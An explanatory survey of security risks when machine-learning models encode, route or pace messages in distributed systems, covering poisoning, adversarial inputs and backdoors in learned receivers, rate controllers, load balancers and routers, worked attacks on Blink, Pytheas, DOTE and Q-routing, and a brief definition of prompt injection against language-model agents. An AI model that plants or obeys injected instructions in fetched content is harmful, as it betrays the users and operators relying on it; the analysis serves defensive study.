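# Security risks of machine learning used for communication between distributed system components

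## Where machine learning sits in a distributed system's communication

A distributed system is a group of computers that do one job together by exchanging messages over a network. Online shops, mobile phone networks and cloud databases are examples. For most of the history of these systems, engineers wrote fixed rules for how a device turns bits into a signal, which route a packet takes and how fast a sender may transmit. Researchers, and more recently equipment makers, have begun to replace some of these rules with machine-learning models. A *learned component* is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from a model fitted to data. It can enlarge the system's *attack surface*, which is the set of points where an attacker can influence or observe the system.

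For example, a customer of a repair service might photograph a broken washing machine and type a question. The phone sends both over a mobile network and then the internet. The company's load balancer, a machine that spreads incoming work across several identical servers, passes the request to one of them. A program on that server uses a language model to process the question, queries a second program about spare parts, and writes an answer. The phones are the clients, and everything between them and the servers is the network.

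A network's *data plane* forwards traffic, and its *control plane* decides how to forward it. *(Self) Driving Under the Influence* (Meier, Holterbach and colleagues, 2019) points out that in a traditional network the control plane's decisions do not depend on the traffic in the data plane, so an attacker must first get access to the control plane to change a route. Many learned components, however, take their inputs from the traffic itself.

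### Four jobs a model can take over

**Encoding a message.** Before the phone can transmit the photo, it has to turn bits, or the standard symbols that stand for them, into the signal values that the antenna sends. *Deep-OFDM* (2025) describes a learned encoder running on real radios. A conventional error-correcting code first adds redundancy to the data, a neural network then reshapes the resulting symbols, and a standard method called OFDM spreads them over many narrow frequencies. The design is meant for fast-moving devices, but the test used two radios about 5 metres apart indoors, with nothing moving. The test is therefore evidence that the encoder works on hardware, but not that it copes with motion in the field.

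Engineers often train an encoder and its decoder together as an autoencoder. The encoder sends the decoder a *latent representation*, the vector of numbers that a neural network uses internally to represent its input. *Semantic communication* sends a learned representation of a message's meaning instead of its exact bits. The repair service's phone might then transmit only what a server needs to recognise the fault, rather than the photo itself.

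**Writing or interpreting a message.** The base station's receiver has to turn the distorted signal back into bits. *Has The Physical Layer Matured?* (2026) uses the term *neural receiver* for any receiver in which neural networks improve or replace one or more processing steps. Its input is the received signal, including pilots, which are symbols the receiver knows in advance and uses to estimate the distortion. Some designs output a better estimate of the distortion, while the most ambitious produce the output of the entire receiver chain. *Design and Over-the-Air Evaluation of a Digital Twin-Driven Site-Specific Neural Receiver* (2026) compares a conventional receiver with two neural ones, one trained on standard channel models and one on the particular site. The test used a 5G link in a corner corridor, with a user terminal at five positions, four of them out of the base station's line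 of sight.

Higher up, the message is text. A language model takes text as input and produces text that another program may treat as a request or a fact. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes language-model *agents* that also take actions, such as browsing the web or running commands in a computer's terminal. The repair service's two programs, one for questions and one for parts, are such agents.

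Some distributed systems use machine learning to choose a message's destination or path. A load balancer takes a request and some measure of how busy the servers are, and picks the server that should handle the request. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) studies Park, a learned load-balancing policy for a distributed store that keeps copies of its data on several servers. A learned router chooses links for packets, and a *model router* chooses which of several language models answers a query.

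**Setting the sending rate.** Congestion control algorithms decide how fast the phone sends data. Sending too fast causes queues and packet loss in the network, while sending too slowly wastes capacity. Classical algorithms, such as CUBIC, follow hand-written formulas, but Aurora, which Jay and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses a neural network. According to *CCLab* (2026), Aurora's input is a history of latency, throughput and loss, and its output is an adjustment to the sending rate.

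*Fair-Aurora* (2026) reports that Aurora used 93% of a link whose capacity varied over time, nearly 30 percentage points more than CUBIC on the same link. *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (2025) notes that experiments with Aurora sent a single flow of data down a single path, so the figure may not hold on most real links, which carry many flows at once. Sage, a later controller, learned from recordings of many existing algorithms at work and runs inside the Linux kernel.

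Most of these systems are research prototypes. In radio, *End-to-End Deep Learning in Wireless Communication Systems* (2026) cites vendors' demonstrations of neural receivers and learned signal patterns on 5G-compliant test equipment as early evidence that such parts can fit into realistic radios, though these demonstrations are still some way short of everyday use.

In all four jobs, the model helps carry out the communication. Federated learning is a different subject because its machines communicate to train a model. Each client computes an update from its own data, and a server combines the updates. If the customers' phones jointly trained a fault classifier, that would be federated learning, whereas using a trained model to encode the photos would be learned communication. Models that inspect traffic for signs of intrusion are also outside the subject, since they don't encode, interpret,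 route or pace messages.

### How the models learn

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called *parameters*. During training, a program measures how wrong the model's outputs are, a quantity called the *loss*. It then computes the *gradient*, which gives, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. The program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process. A neural receiver can learn this way because its designers know which bits they sent and can check the output against them.

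Routing and rate control have no correct answers to train a model on. For example, we can measure how long a request took, but we don't know which server was the right one for it. *Reinforcement learning* trains a model on this kind of feedback. The *state* is the condition of the environment, the *reward* is a number that scores what happened, and the *policy* is the rule that turns what the model observes into an action.

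Peshkin and Savova, in *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Routing*, an early simulation study, give a version simple enough to follow by hand. Every router learns separately. The state includes all the queues, packets and links in the network, but a router observes only the destination *o* of the packet in front of it. For each destination and each outgoing link *a* it stores a score θ(o,a), and it picks a link with probability

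μ(a | o) = exp(θ(o,a)/Ξ) / Σ exp(θ(o,a′)/Ξ),

where the sum runs over all its links. The temperature Ξ sets how often the router tries links with lower scores. When the packet arrives, an acknowledgment brings back a reward *r* that depends on the delivery time. Leaving aside a discount for later rewards, the router adds αr(1 − μ)/Ξ to the score of the link it used and subtracts αrμ/Ξ from the score of each other link, where α is the step size and μ is that link's own probability.

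Suppose two links have equal scores, and Ξ = 1, α = 0.1 and r = 1. The link that the router used gains 0.05 and the other loses 0.05, so the chance of using the same link next time rises from 50% to about 52.5%. The routing policy develops through many such updates. In one simulated network, with a bottleneck between its two halves, the learned policy split heavy traffic across two bridges and beat a shortest-path method that had information about every queue. However, anyone who can alter the measured delivery times can change the scores.

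Some models, such as Sage, stop learning before deployment, while others continue afterwards. PCC Vivace, another rate controller, keeps testing small changes to its rate and adjusts according to the results. *End-to-End Deep Learning in Wireless Communication Systems* describes a radio design that retunes its receiver on signals that arrive after deployment. An attacker has more time to influence what a model learns if it keeps learning after deployment.

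A *language model* learns from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The company's instructions, the customer's question and any web page the program has fetched all reach the model as one sequence. In *prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in content that the designers meant the model to treat as data.

### How attackers exploit a model

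Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss on fixed data. An attacker who knows the parameters can instead keep them fixed and change the input to increase the loss. Vassilev and colleagues describe a method that does this in a single step, and a stronger one, projected gradient descent, that takes many steps and after each one brings the input back within a permitted amount of change. For images, that limit usually keeps the change too small for a person to notice. In a network, the limit might be on a transmitter's power or on how many milliseconds someone can delay a packet.

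| Term | Meaning | Example in the repair service |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | An input that an attacker crafts to make a trained model give a wrong or attacker-chosen output | A nearby transmitter adds a weak signal, and the neural receiver decodes the wrong bits |
| Poisoning | Influencing the data from which a model learns so that it later behaves badly | Many phones report false delays until the load balancer learns to avoid a healthy server |
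| Backdoor | Hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only with a chosen trigger | A supplier's rate controller nearly stops sending when acknowledgments arrive in a certain rhythm |
| White-box attacker | One who knows the model's parameters | Someone downloads the same public rate controller that the company runs |
| Black-box attacker | One who can only supply inputs and watch effects | A customer sends requests and times the replies |
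| Transfer attack | An attack that someone builds on a substitute model and then uses against the real one | An attacker trains a private load balancer, finds requests that mislead it, and sends them to the company |

White-box access is a plausible assumption here because Orca, Sage and several other learned rate controllers are publicly available. Meier and colleagues also assume, as a matter of principle, that attackers know everything about a system except secrets such as cryptographic keys.

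Black-box attacks are harder to judge from work in other fields. Vassilev and colleagues note that recent techniques can fool a classifier, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries, but those attackers see the model's answer to each query. *Learned Systems Security* (Schuster, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) studies systems that use a model's predictions only internally, to run faster or use less memory. A customer of the repair service, for example, can see how long a reply took but not which server the load balancer picked, so the usual ways of estimating a gradient from a model's answers do not directly apply.

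### Security goals and the three attackers

*Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) sets out the security goals that internet engineers commonly use. *Confidentiality* means that data are kept secret from unintended listeners. *Integrity* means that the data received are the same as the data sent. *Availability* means that legitimate users can use the service, and a denial-of-service attack is an attempt to stop them. *Encryption* protects confidentiality by making a message unreadable without a key. *Authentication* establishes who sent a message, and cryptographic checks on its contents let the recipient reject altered copies.

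Integrity has a further meaning for a model. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "integrity violation" for an attack that forces a model to perform against its intended purpose. If a registered phone reports a false delay, the load balancer makes a bad choice even if every byte arrives exactly as the phone sent it.

What an attacker can do depends heavily on its position in the system. A *legitimate participant* is a client, server or agent that the system has admitted. It holds valid keys, so its messages pass authentication whatever they contain. Rescorla and Korver's standard threat model excludes this attacker because it assumes that the machines at both ends are uncompromised. Schuster and colleagues treat it as a main threat in their model, because customers who do not trust one another often share the same learned component.

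An attacker *on the path* controls a point between the two ends, such as a café's wireless router. *RFC 9000*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's standard for the transport protocol QUIC, lists what such an attacker can do to encrypted and authenticated traffic: inspect, delay, reorder or drop packets, and inject new ones. The attacker cannot change the authenticated part of a packet and have the recipient accept it. That is strong protection for a photo in transit, but a rate controller takes delay and loss as its input, and the attacker can still manipulate both. Meier and colleagues also consider a hostile network operator, who has these powers at every point in the network and can change its configuration.

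An *outsider* can only send traffic. This attacker has no valid keys, cannot hold back anyone else's packets and may not even receive replies. Rescorla and Korver call this a blind attack. (The off-path attacker in the IETF's standard is somewhat stronger, because it can observe copies of the packets.) An outsider can still congest a link that the repair service uses, which changes the delays that its phones measure. Over radio, an outsider is stronger still, because a transmitter within range can mix its signal with the phone's without being on the path.

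## Why a learned component adds attack surface

Attackers could delay packets and congest links long before networks used machine learning, so a successful attack on a learned component is weak evidence that the model made the system less secure. The model adds risk if the same attacker can now do harm that fixed rules would have prevented.

*Learned-Database Systems Security* (Schuster, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of their 2022 work on learned systems, presents a framework for finding where a learned component adds attack surface. It traces the added exposure to two root causes: a model creates flows of information that the system did not have before, and its worst-case behaviour is often weaker than that of the code it replaces.

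### New information flows and weaker worst cases

The repair service's load balancer illustrates both causes. Under round robin, one of the simplest fixed rules, the balancer sends requests to the servers in turn. With four servers, each gets 250 of any 1,000 requests, regardless of what customers report. Suppose the company replaces this rule with a model that learns from the delays that phones report. One customer's reports then change the model's parameters, which determine where the next customer's request goes. The delay that a customer measures also depends partly on what the model learned from other customers. An attacker might therefore be able to worsen a stranger's service or learn something about a stranger's traffic.

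The worst case is weaker because training usually lowers the average loss, on which a rare, severe failure has little effect. For example, a learned balancer might save 1 millisecond on 9,999 requests out of 10,000 and lose a second on the remaining one. It would still save about 0.9 milliseconds per request on average, so training would favour it over the fixed rule. But an attacker who works out what triggers the bad case can trigger it repeatedly, and the average then no longer describes the service that customers get.

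A database uses an index to find a record from its key. A conventional index is often a balanced tree, in which the number of search steps grows slowly with the number of records, whatever the keys are. A learned index instead uses a model to predict where the record is. Schuster and colleagues poisoned one such index so that its memory use grew exponentially, and it crashed within seconds.

### From an attack on the model to an attack on the system

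The framework has three steps. An analyst first finds the model inside the system and establishes what it predicts and from which data. The analyst then asks which known attacks on models, such as poisoning or adversarial inputs, could apply to it. Finally, the analyst works out whether someone with realistic access to the system could carry out those attacks, and how the model's errors would affect the whole system.

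A model's error may do little harm. If a learned index predicts the wrong position, the database can search nearby and still find the record, so the customer gets a correct answer slightly late. A packet sent over the wrong link may also arrive late but intact. But if that link belongs to an attacker, the attacker can drop the packet or record who is communicating with whom.

Peshkin and Savova simulated a router that scores each outgoing link by how quickly packets arrive. The model is the table of scores, and its training data are the delivery times of all users' packets. The router keeps learning while it runs, so poisoning is the obvious candidate for an attack. An attacker who delays packets on one link lowers that link's score relative to the others. Other users' traffic then moves to different links, and the harm depends on where it goes.

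The 2022 table of exposed systems includes routing, but the researchers based this on an argument and did not attack a network. In their three working attacks, all on databases or index structures, they crashed an index, recovered past queries from a database, and learned about other users' keys by timing their own queries. In 2022 they called adversarial machine learning a universal threat against learned systems. The 2025 version limits this claim to learned components in database systems, which fits the experiments better. The framework gives good reasons to expect security problems in learned routing, but someone still has to demonstrate them on a network.

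### Why the attacker's position is also harder

Attacks on image classifiers are a poor guide to how easy this would be, because the repair service's customers see only delays, not the balancer's choices. Delays vary for many other reasons, so one measurement gives very little information about the model's output.

Changing the input is also harder. An attacker can set each pixel of an image, but can't write "90% busy" into the balancer's measurements. The attacker has to send enough requests to make the server busy, which costs money and changes several inputs at once. Following the gradient might require a longer delay together with a shorter queue, and no pattern of requests may produce both. Some adversarial inputs that would be very damaging in theory may therefore be impossible to create with real traffic.

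The system often measures its own reward, which also makes it harder to poison. In many poisoning attacks on classifiers, the attacker supplies training examples with false labels. Peshkin and Savova's router instead computes its reward from the delivery time, so an attacker who wants it to treat a link as slow must slow the link or interfere with the acknowledgments.

A rough calculation shows how much protection this gives. In the earlier example, the router has two equally good links, Ξ = 1, α = 0.1, and a prompt delivery earns a reward of 1. Suppose an attacker on one link delays every packet there enough to halve its reward. That link still gains a little from each delivery, but the other link gains more, so the attacked link falls behind. If every update took its average value, the router would go from sending half of its packets over the attacked link to sending a tenth after about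 130 packets. The attacker would have delayed only about 31 of them, because the router sends fewer packets over that link as the attack proceeds. This is a toy router with no other traffic and no noise. Even so, an attacker who can affect the score only through real delays can move it a long way by delaying relatively few packets.

The protection largely disappears when a system accepts measurements from its users. Pytheas, a framework for improving video streaming, groups similar clients and relies on the quality they report. Meier and colleagues argue that a few dishonest clients would therefore worsen the service for the rest of their group.

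### When traffic steers the network

Meier and colleagues raise a similar concern, using the history of the telephone. In the 1960s, the phone system used audible tones to start and end calls and to set up long-distance connections. It sent these tones over the same channel as the callers' voices, a design called in-band signalling. Some people built "blue boxes" that reproduced the tones to make free long-distance calls. The phone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel, where callers could not imitate them.

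Traditional computer networks get similar protection from separating the control plane from the data plane. Attackers can still send false routing messages, and they have hijacked traffic this way through BGP, the protocol networks use to announce which destinations they can reach. But few people have access to a router that runs BGP, whereas anyone with an internet connection can send packets.

Keeping control signals separate from traffic can make a network slow to react. After a failure, a control plane can keep sending traffic along a broken path for hundreds of seconds, or overload one path while a much better one is unused. Researchers want to build systems that watch the traffic because they can react sooner. Meier and colleagues accept this reason and say that data-driven networks should be widely deployed. But they object that these designs bring back in-band signalling, because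 the traffic once again carries the signals that control the network.

One way to describe the attack surface is to separate a system's algorithm from its state, meaning what it currently remembers about the traffic. Only someone with an operator's privileges can change the algorithm, but a single infected computer may be able to change the state, because the state comes from packets, including their header values, contents and timing.

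The telephone analogy is useful but inexact. A blue box sent a command, and the exchange executed it. A network only infers conditions from delay and loss, so an attacker may need to supply a good deal of false evidence to have any effect. The phone companies' remedy also doesn't fit. A network that didn't use its own traffic as a signal would be safe from false signals, but it would lose the quick reactions for which engineers adopted the new design.

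A larger difficulty with using this argument against machine learning in particular is that some of its best examples contain none. Meier and colleagues say that they don't restrict their focus to machine learning. Blink, which they attacked in simulation, reroutes traffic when half of the connections it is watching retransmit packets, a threshold chosen by a person. RON, a system from 2001 in which computers relay traffic for one another, changes path when its test packets reveal poor performance, so an attacker on the path could divert traffic by delaying or dropping those packets. The argument makes a strong case that letting traffic steer a network is dangerous, but a much weaker one that a learned steering rule is more dangerous than a hand-written one.

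### Caches, branch predictors and ordinary TCP

Many parts of ordinary computers adapt to their inputs, and Schuster and colleagues' two root causes appear there too. A cache, which keeps copies of recently used data for quick access, can have a bad worst case without any training. If it has room for four items and always discards the one that has gone unused for longest, a program that requests five items in rotation will miss every time, because the cache discards each item just before it is requested again. A shared cache also creates an information flow, because one program can learn which data another has just used by timing its own requests.

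Branch predictors are a closer parallel. When a program can continue in two ways, the processor uses past behavior to guess which one it will take, so that it can start work early. In the Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, an attacker trains the predictor so that another program briefly executes instructions it should not, leaving traces of its secrets in the cache. This is effectively poisoning, although most people would not call the predictor a machine-learning model.

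Network devices have the same weakness. Meier and colleagues give the example of Bloom filters, compact tables that some monitoring systems use to record what they have seen. Engineers often size these tables for average traffic, so an attacker can fill one with chosen items and make the network's statistics inaccurate. Meier and colleagues also discuss SP-PIFO, a method for sending packets in order of priority, which relies on packets of different priorities arriving in random order. An attacker can send them in an unhelpful order, which may make the method delay or drop packets. People optimised both designs for the usual case, much as training optimises a model.

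TCP, the protocol that has long controlled the sending rate of most internet traffic, is the strongest evidence that a protocol can be vulnerable without a learned component. A TCP sender treats an acknowledgment as evidence that data have arrived and that it may send more. *TCP Congestion Control with a Misbehaving Receiver* (Savage, Cardwell et al., 1999) showed that a dishonest receiver, such as a web client seeking faster downloads, can exploit this to make a standard sender transmit arbitrarily fast while still getting its data reliably. The attacks worked against behaviour specified in the standard, so they didn't depend on a programmer's mistake.

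*Misbehaving TCP Receivers Can Cause Internet-Wide Congestion Collapse* describes an attacker who wants to cause damage rather than get a faster download. The attacker sends acknowledgments to many senders at once for data that have not arrived. The senders all speed up, and their combined traffic fills the network paths. In the worst case, this multiplies the attacker's bandwidth by a factor of 30 million, so one kilobit of acknowledgments per second would produce 30 gigabits of traffic per second. TCP's rules are entirely hand-written, yet it would be hard to find a more serious failure in a learned rate controller.

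We would therefore learn little about neural networks from an experiment in which false acknowledgments fool a neural rate controller. Savage and colleagues showed that designers can modify TCP to remove the same flaw. For instance, a sender might put an unpredictable number in each packet and accept only acknowledgments that return it. That check would protect a learned controller as well as it protects TCP, but it would not protect either one from someone on the network path who actually delays packets.

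Fixed rules are easier to correct than a neural network when the fault lies in how the algorithm reacts. An engineer who finds that CUBIC reacts badly to some pattern of delays can trace the problem to a particular part of its formula and change that part. A neural network's behaviour depends on many parameters, so the engineer would probably have to retrain it and then check that retraining had not created a new bad case.

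### Comparing with a non-learned version

These cases suggest checking whether each attack on a learned component would also work on a non-learned version. If it wouldn't, the model has added to the attack surface. An attack that works on both versions is still a problem for the operator, but removing the model won't solve it.

How much attack surface a learned component adds depends on the non-learned version it is compared with. Suppose some customers of the repair service report false delays. Round robin ignores these reports. A hand-written rule that always picks the server with the lowest reported delay may be even easier to manipulate than a model, because it relies only on the latest report. Comparing the model with round robin therefore measures the added risk of adapting to reports at all, while comparing it with the lowest-delay rule measures the added risk of learning how to adapt.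 A company deciding whether to install the model should compare it with the method the company uses now.

A learned component may also resist some attacks better than a fixed rule. A customer who sends nearly all of a load balancer's traffic could make every fourth request resource-intensive, and round robin over four servers would send all of those requests to the same server. A model that accounts for how busy each server is might well spread them out.

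In a fair comparison of overall security between a learned component and a conventional one, the attacker has the same access, budget and aim against each, and can search for the worst input to each. Reusing an input found for one component doesn't meet this standard. Suppose an attacker finds a pattern of delays that ruins a neural rate controller, then tries it on CUBIC. If CUBIC is unharmed, the pattern exploits something particular to the neural controller. This doesn't show that CUBIC is safer, because nobody has searched for the pattern that hurts CUBIC most.

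Researchers should report throughput with and without the attack for both the learned controller and the conventional one, because the learned controller's percentage drop alone doesn't show whether its users are worse off than they would be with the conventional one. Suppose an attack cuts a learned controller's throughput from 90 to 50 megabits per second, and CUBIC's from 60 to 50. The learned controller loses four times as much, but its users are no worse off than CUBIC's during the attack and better off the rest of the time. If its throughput had fallen to 5 megabits per second instead, its users would have been worse off during the attack than with CUBIC.

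The test also applies to information leaks. With any load balancer, the repair service's reply times reveal something about how busy it is. A learned balancer adds a leak only if an observer can infer something from its behaviour that they could not have inferred from the fixed rule's.

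## False measurements fed to learned routing

Blink, which reroutes traffic using a fixed rule, is a useful baseline for attacks on learned routing. It runs in programmable network devices and is designed to detect a broken path before the routing protocol announces it. A TCP sender retransmits a packet when no acknowledgment comes back, so many retransmissions towards the same block of addresses suggest that the path to them has failed. Once half of the connections it monitors retransmit packets, Blink sends the traffic for those addresses to a different neighbouring router.

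### Taking over Blink's sample

Anyone can fake a retransmission by sending the same packet twice, but getting Blink to monitor the fake is harder. For each block of addresses, Blink monitors only a small sample of flows, for example 64, where a flow is the stream of packets that belong to one connection. Each monitored flow occupies one cell in a table. When a flow ends or sends no packets for 2 seconds, Blink gives its cell to another flow. Every 8.5 minutes, it empties all the cells and starts again.

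Meier and colleagues exploited the fact that ordinary flows end, while an attacker can keep a flow going indefinitely. An attack flow that gets into a cell therefore stays there until the next reset. Let *q* be the attacker's share of the flows, *T* the average time that a legitimate flow keeps its cell, and *t* the time since the last reset. The cell has had about *t*/*T* chances to change hands, and each newcomer is legitimate with probability 1 − *q*. The attacker fails to get the cell only if every newcomer is legitimate, so the probability that the attacker holds it is

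p = 1 − (1 − q)^(t/T).

Meier and colleagues set *q* to 0.0525 and took *T* = 8.37 seconds from a recorded trace of internet traffic. Just before the reset, *t*/*T* is about 61, and 0.9475 to the power of 61 is about 0.037. Each cell therefore has a 96% chance of holding an attack flow, so the attacker can expect to occupy about 62 of the 64 cells and needs only 32.

By the formula, the expected number of attack flows reaches 32 after about 108 seconds, sooner than in the published results. The paper's caption gives an average of 172 seconds, by which time the formula would predict about 43 attack flows, and its text gives a simulated result of about 200 seconds. The paper does not explain the difference, but it matters little for the attack, since even 200 seconds leaves the attacker about five minutes before the reset.

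The simulations ran a working implementation of Blink 50 times, with 2,000 legitimate flows and 105 malicious ones. They measured how fast the malicious flows fill the sample, but not how much harm the rerouting does. The attacker only has to send packets that pass a Blink device on their way to the victim's addresses, and doesn't have to complete a TCP connection with the victim. Five per cent of the traffic to a popular destination is a lot, but Meier and colleagues think a small botnet (a group of infected computers under one person's control) could supply it. The attacker could then trigger a reroute, perhaps onto a path that the attacker controls.

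Meier and colleagues propose a separate supervisor to check such systems in general, and also suggest a specific test for Blink. After a real failure, each sender's retransmission time depends on its usual round-trip time. Blink could record round-trip times for many flows, calculate when retransmissions should arrive after a failure, and ignore a burst that doesn't match. An attacker would then need to know the round-trip times of other people's connections.

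The same weakness may affect networks that choose paths by measured performance. Google's Espresso and Facebook's EdgeConnect passively measure traffic and send it along the best-performing path. Meier and colleagues say an attacker could slow the flows on one path until these systems choose another, but did not test this.

### False reports in Pytheas

An attacker can target Pytheas, the video-streaming framework that groups similar clients, by reporting poor quality, without having to send traffic through a particular device as with Blink. Pytheas makes decisions for a whole group, mostly using the option that has worked best for that group and occasionally trying the others, an approach known as exploration and exploitation.

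Suppose the repair service streams instruction videos from two sites, and a group of 100 customers rates them out of 5. Honest customers give site A an average of 4.0, while site B has a 3.7. If ten of the customers are bots that rate site A at 0, its average falls to 3.6. A system that compared only averages would move all 100 customers to the worse site, although 90 of them had reported accurately. If site B couldn't handle the extra customers, their video quality would fall further.

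Pytheas's algorithm is more complicated than an average, and Meier and colleagues argued from its design without running the attack. They also describe a version in which an attacker on the network path slows some clients' traffic to one site but not to the other. The clients then report accurate measurements, so checking their honesty would not help. Pytheas groups clients by features such as location and internet provider, so the attacker can often guess who belongs to a group.

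Pytheas pools customers' reports so that a new customer can benefit from what similar customers have already experienced. Pooling also lets the bots harm other customers, which they could not do if each customer chose a site from their own measurements alone.

Meier and colleagues suggest looking at how quality varies within a group. If a few clients report low throughput and the rest report high, Pytheas could handle the few separately. Using the median rating would have a similar effect in the example, since the median would stay at 4.0. However, a real fault that affects only ten customers would produce the same pattern as ten bots, so this defence may leave some honest customers with poor service.

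### Learned traffic engineering

Large companies connect their data centres through private networks. *Traffic engineering* means deciding how much traffic to send along each path so that no link becomes too busy. The usual method forecasts the traffic between every pair of sites, then uses the forecast in a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. *A Deep Learning Perspective on Network Routing* (Perry, Frujeri and colleagues, 2023) introduced DOTE, which replaces both steps with one neural network.

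DOTE takes a series of recent *traffic matrices* as input. Each matrix is a table of how much traffic every site sent to every other site during an interval of a few minutes. DOTE outputs the share of the next interval's traffic to send along each path. During training, a program applies those shares to the traffic that actually followed and uses the *maximum link utilisation*, the load on the busiest link divided by its capacity, as the loss.

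A network with two links shows how the training works. Suppose each link can carry 10 gigabits per second. Traffic from site A can use either link, but traffic from site B can use only link 2. Site A sends 10 gigabits per second and site B sends 2. If *x* is the share of A's traffic on link 1, the two utilisations are

link 1: x, and link 2: (1 − x) + 0.2.

With an even split, link 1 is at 50% and link 2 at 70%, so the loss is 0.7. Raising *x* by 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.01, so training raises *x* until it reaches 0.6 and both links are at 60%. In DOTE, a neural network computes *x*, so training adjusts that network's parameters instead of *x* itself. It does so for thousands of recorded traffic matrices and all paths at once.

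Now suppose site B serves the public, and an attacker suddenly requests enough data to raise the site's traffic from 2 to 8. The model has seen only the earlier traffic, so it keeps *x* at 0.6. Link 2 has to carry 4 from site A and 8 from site B, which is 120% of its capacity, and it drops packets. With *x* = 0.9, both links would have been at 90%. The attack would work equally well without a learned component. A linear program with the same out-of-date forecast would also have chosen 0.6, because it too has to choose paths before the traffic arrives.

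The attacker could also send the extra traffic first and then stop. If the model predicts that site B will keep sending 8, it sets *x* to 0.9, which puts link 1 at 90% and link 2 at 30%, when the best choice would put both at 60%. The highest link utilization is therefore 1.5 times the optimum, compared with 1.33 times in the first attack. But only the first attack overloads a link, so this ratio is a poor measure of harm.

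DOTE has advantages over forecasting. Perry and colleagues tested it on public data and on months of records from Microsoft's private network. Its choices almost matched those of a hypothetical planner that knew future traffic, and it ran 10 to 100 times faster than solving a linear program. They also proved that the training method reaches the best possible average loss under certain assumptions about the traffic. But as with the learned load balancer, a good average doesn't rule out a rare, severe failure.

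Ordinary traffic can sometimes cause such failures. Perry and colleagues saw customer-facing traffic on Microsoft's network exceed 100 times its average for extended periods. *FIGRET* (2024), a paper on a rival learned method, found that DOTE was close to optimal most of the time on a European research network, but that its performance occasionally dropped and tended to be worse during unexpected bursts. FIGRET balanced normal performance and burst handling better in its designers' tests, which suggests that the weakness comes partly from what DOTE's training rewards. An attacker may therefore only need to imitate bursts that already cause trouble.

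### From a worst case to a practical attack

Researchers can also search for the traffic that makes a learned system perform worst. In *End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems*, Namyar, Schapira and colleagues describe a 2024 tool that does this without an exact model of every component. They used it to find that a state-of-the-art learned traffic-engineering pipeline could perform 6 times worse than the optimum, much worse than its designers had found.

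How serious a result 6 times worse than the optimum is depends on how busy the network would be under the best routing. If the measure is maximum link utilisation and the optimum is 10%, the result is 60%, and users might notice nothing. If the optimum is 50%, the result is 300%, and the busiest link would have to drop two thirds of its traffic.

A search of this kind can set every entry of a traffic matrix to any value. An attacker who rents a few computers can add traffic to only a few entries and can't remove anyone else's. The capacity of the links along the way also limits how much traffic the attacker can add. To exploit DOTE's inputs, the attacker would have to maintain the right pattern over several intervals of a few minutes each, while ordinary customers change the rest of the matrix. The figure of 6 is therefore good evidence that the pipeline has a bad worst case, but it doesn't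 show that an outsider could cause it.

Fixed rules have bad worst cases too. *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (2023) applies a similar search, called MetaOpt, to two hand-designed heuristics for traffic engineering. One saves computing time by forcing smaller demands onto their shortest path. Its gap from the optimum ranged between about 2% on one network and over 33% on another, and the other heuristic's gap reached 22%. These results don't show that the learned system is worse, because they measure the shortfall in traffic carried, which can't exceed 100%, while the earlier figure of 6 times measures link utilisation, which can be many times the optimum.

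The MetaOpt researchers also tried limiting the traffic patterns that the search could use. The worst gaps fell by less than 1%, even though the patterns became sparser and more local. An attacker who controls only a few sites could more easily produce a sparse pattern. The researchers also found that the first shortcut did worse when sites were farther apart, and they used this finding to modify it. In one setting, the modified shortcut's gap was 12.5 times smaller. Finding out how much of the 6-fold gap a realistic attacker could cause would require running the same kind of restricted search on a learned system.

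Conventional traffic engineering, which uses no neural network, can also fail without an attacker. Devraj, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2025), in *Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering*, studied a cloud provider's network in which several controllers each manage one part. The controllers measure demand independently, and their estimates differed by more than 10% for a quarter of site pairs. A small difference in a linear program's input can produce a completely different set of paths. One controller may then send 100 gigabits per second along a path where the next has planned for 50. The researchers found that such conflicts could overload links by 30%. An attacker who could slightly distort one controller's measurements might cause the same conflict.

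Their remedy adds a penalty for extreme splits to the optimisation, so that a small change in demand produces only a small change in paths. In their tests it reduced this congestion by a factor of 14. Any comparison with DOTE should therefore use a linear program with this penalty, since a learned system could otherwise look good only because the linear program was fragile.

Few production networks are likely to face attacks on models like DOTE for now. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Geminet* that existing learned methods remain impractical because they either can't handle changes in the network's layout or need too much computing power. A change to the available paths makes a trained DOTE model unusable until someone retrains it, and large networks can change layout tens of times within a few weeks. An operator who retrained on recent traffic each time would give an attacker repeated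 chances to poison the model. Geminet avoids most of this retraining by learning a general rule for adjusting the traffic split, which it can apply to a new layout.

### How a false delay estimate spreads

DOTE makes its decisions in one place. Other learned routers work separately and exchange estimates, which allows one false number to affect routers that have no direct contact with the attacker. *Q-routing*, an early example of this approach, comes from Boyan and Littman, in *Packet Routing in Dynamically Changing Networks*. Router *x* stores Q_x(d, y), its estimate of the time a packet will take to reach destination *d* if it goes through the neighbouring router *y*. It normally sends each packet to the neighbour with the lowest estimate. The neighbour immediately replies with *t*, its own lowest estimate for the rest of the trip, and *x* makes the change

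ΔQ_x(d, y) = η(q + s + t − Q_x(d, y)).

Here *q* is the time the packet waited at *x*, *s* is the time it took to cross the link, and η is the learning rate, usually 0.5 in the experiments. Router *x* can measure *q* and *s* itself, but it has to accept *t* from its neighbour. The update never uses the packet's final arrival time, although Peshkin and Savova's later design does, through the acknowledgments.

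Suppose each hop takes a packet 1 millisecond, including waiting, and router X normally sends packets through Y, with an estimated delivery time of 4 milliseconds. Y then sends one reply that falsely gives the remaining time as 12 milliseconds. With a learning rate of 0.5, X's new estimate for Y is 4 + 0.5 × (1 + 12 − 4) = 8.5 milliseconds. If X has another neighbour with an estimate of 6 milliseconds, it switches to that neighbour. X then sends nothing more to Y, so it never receives the correct value, and a single false reply can leave it on a slower route indefinitely.

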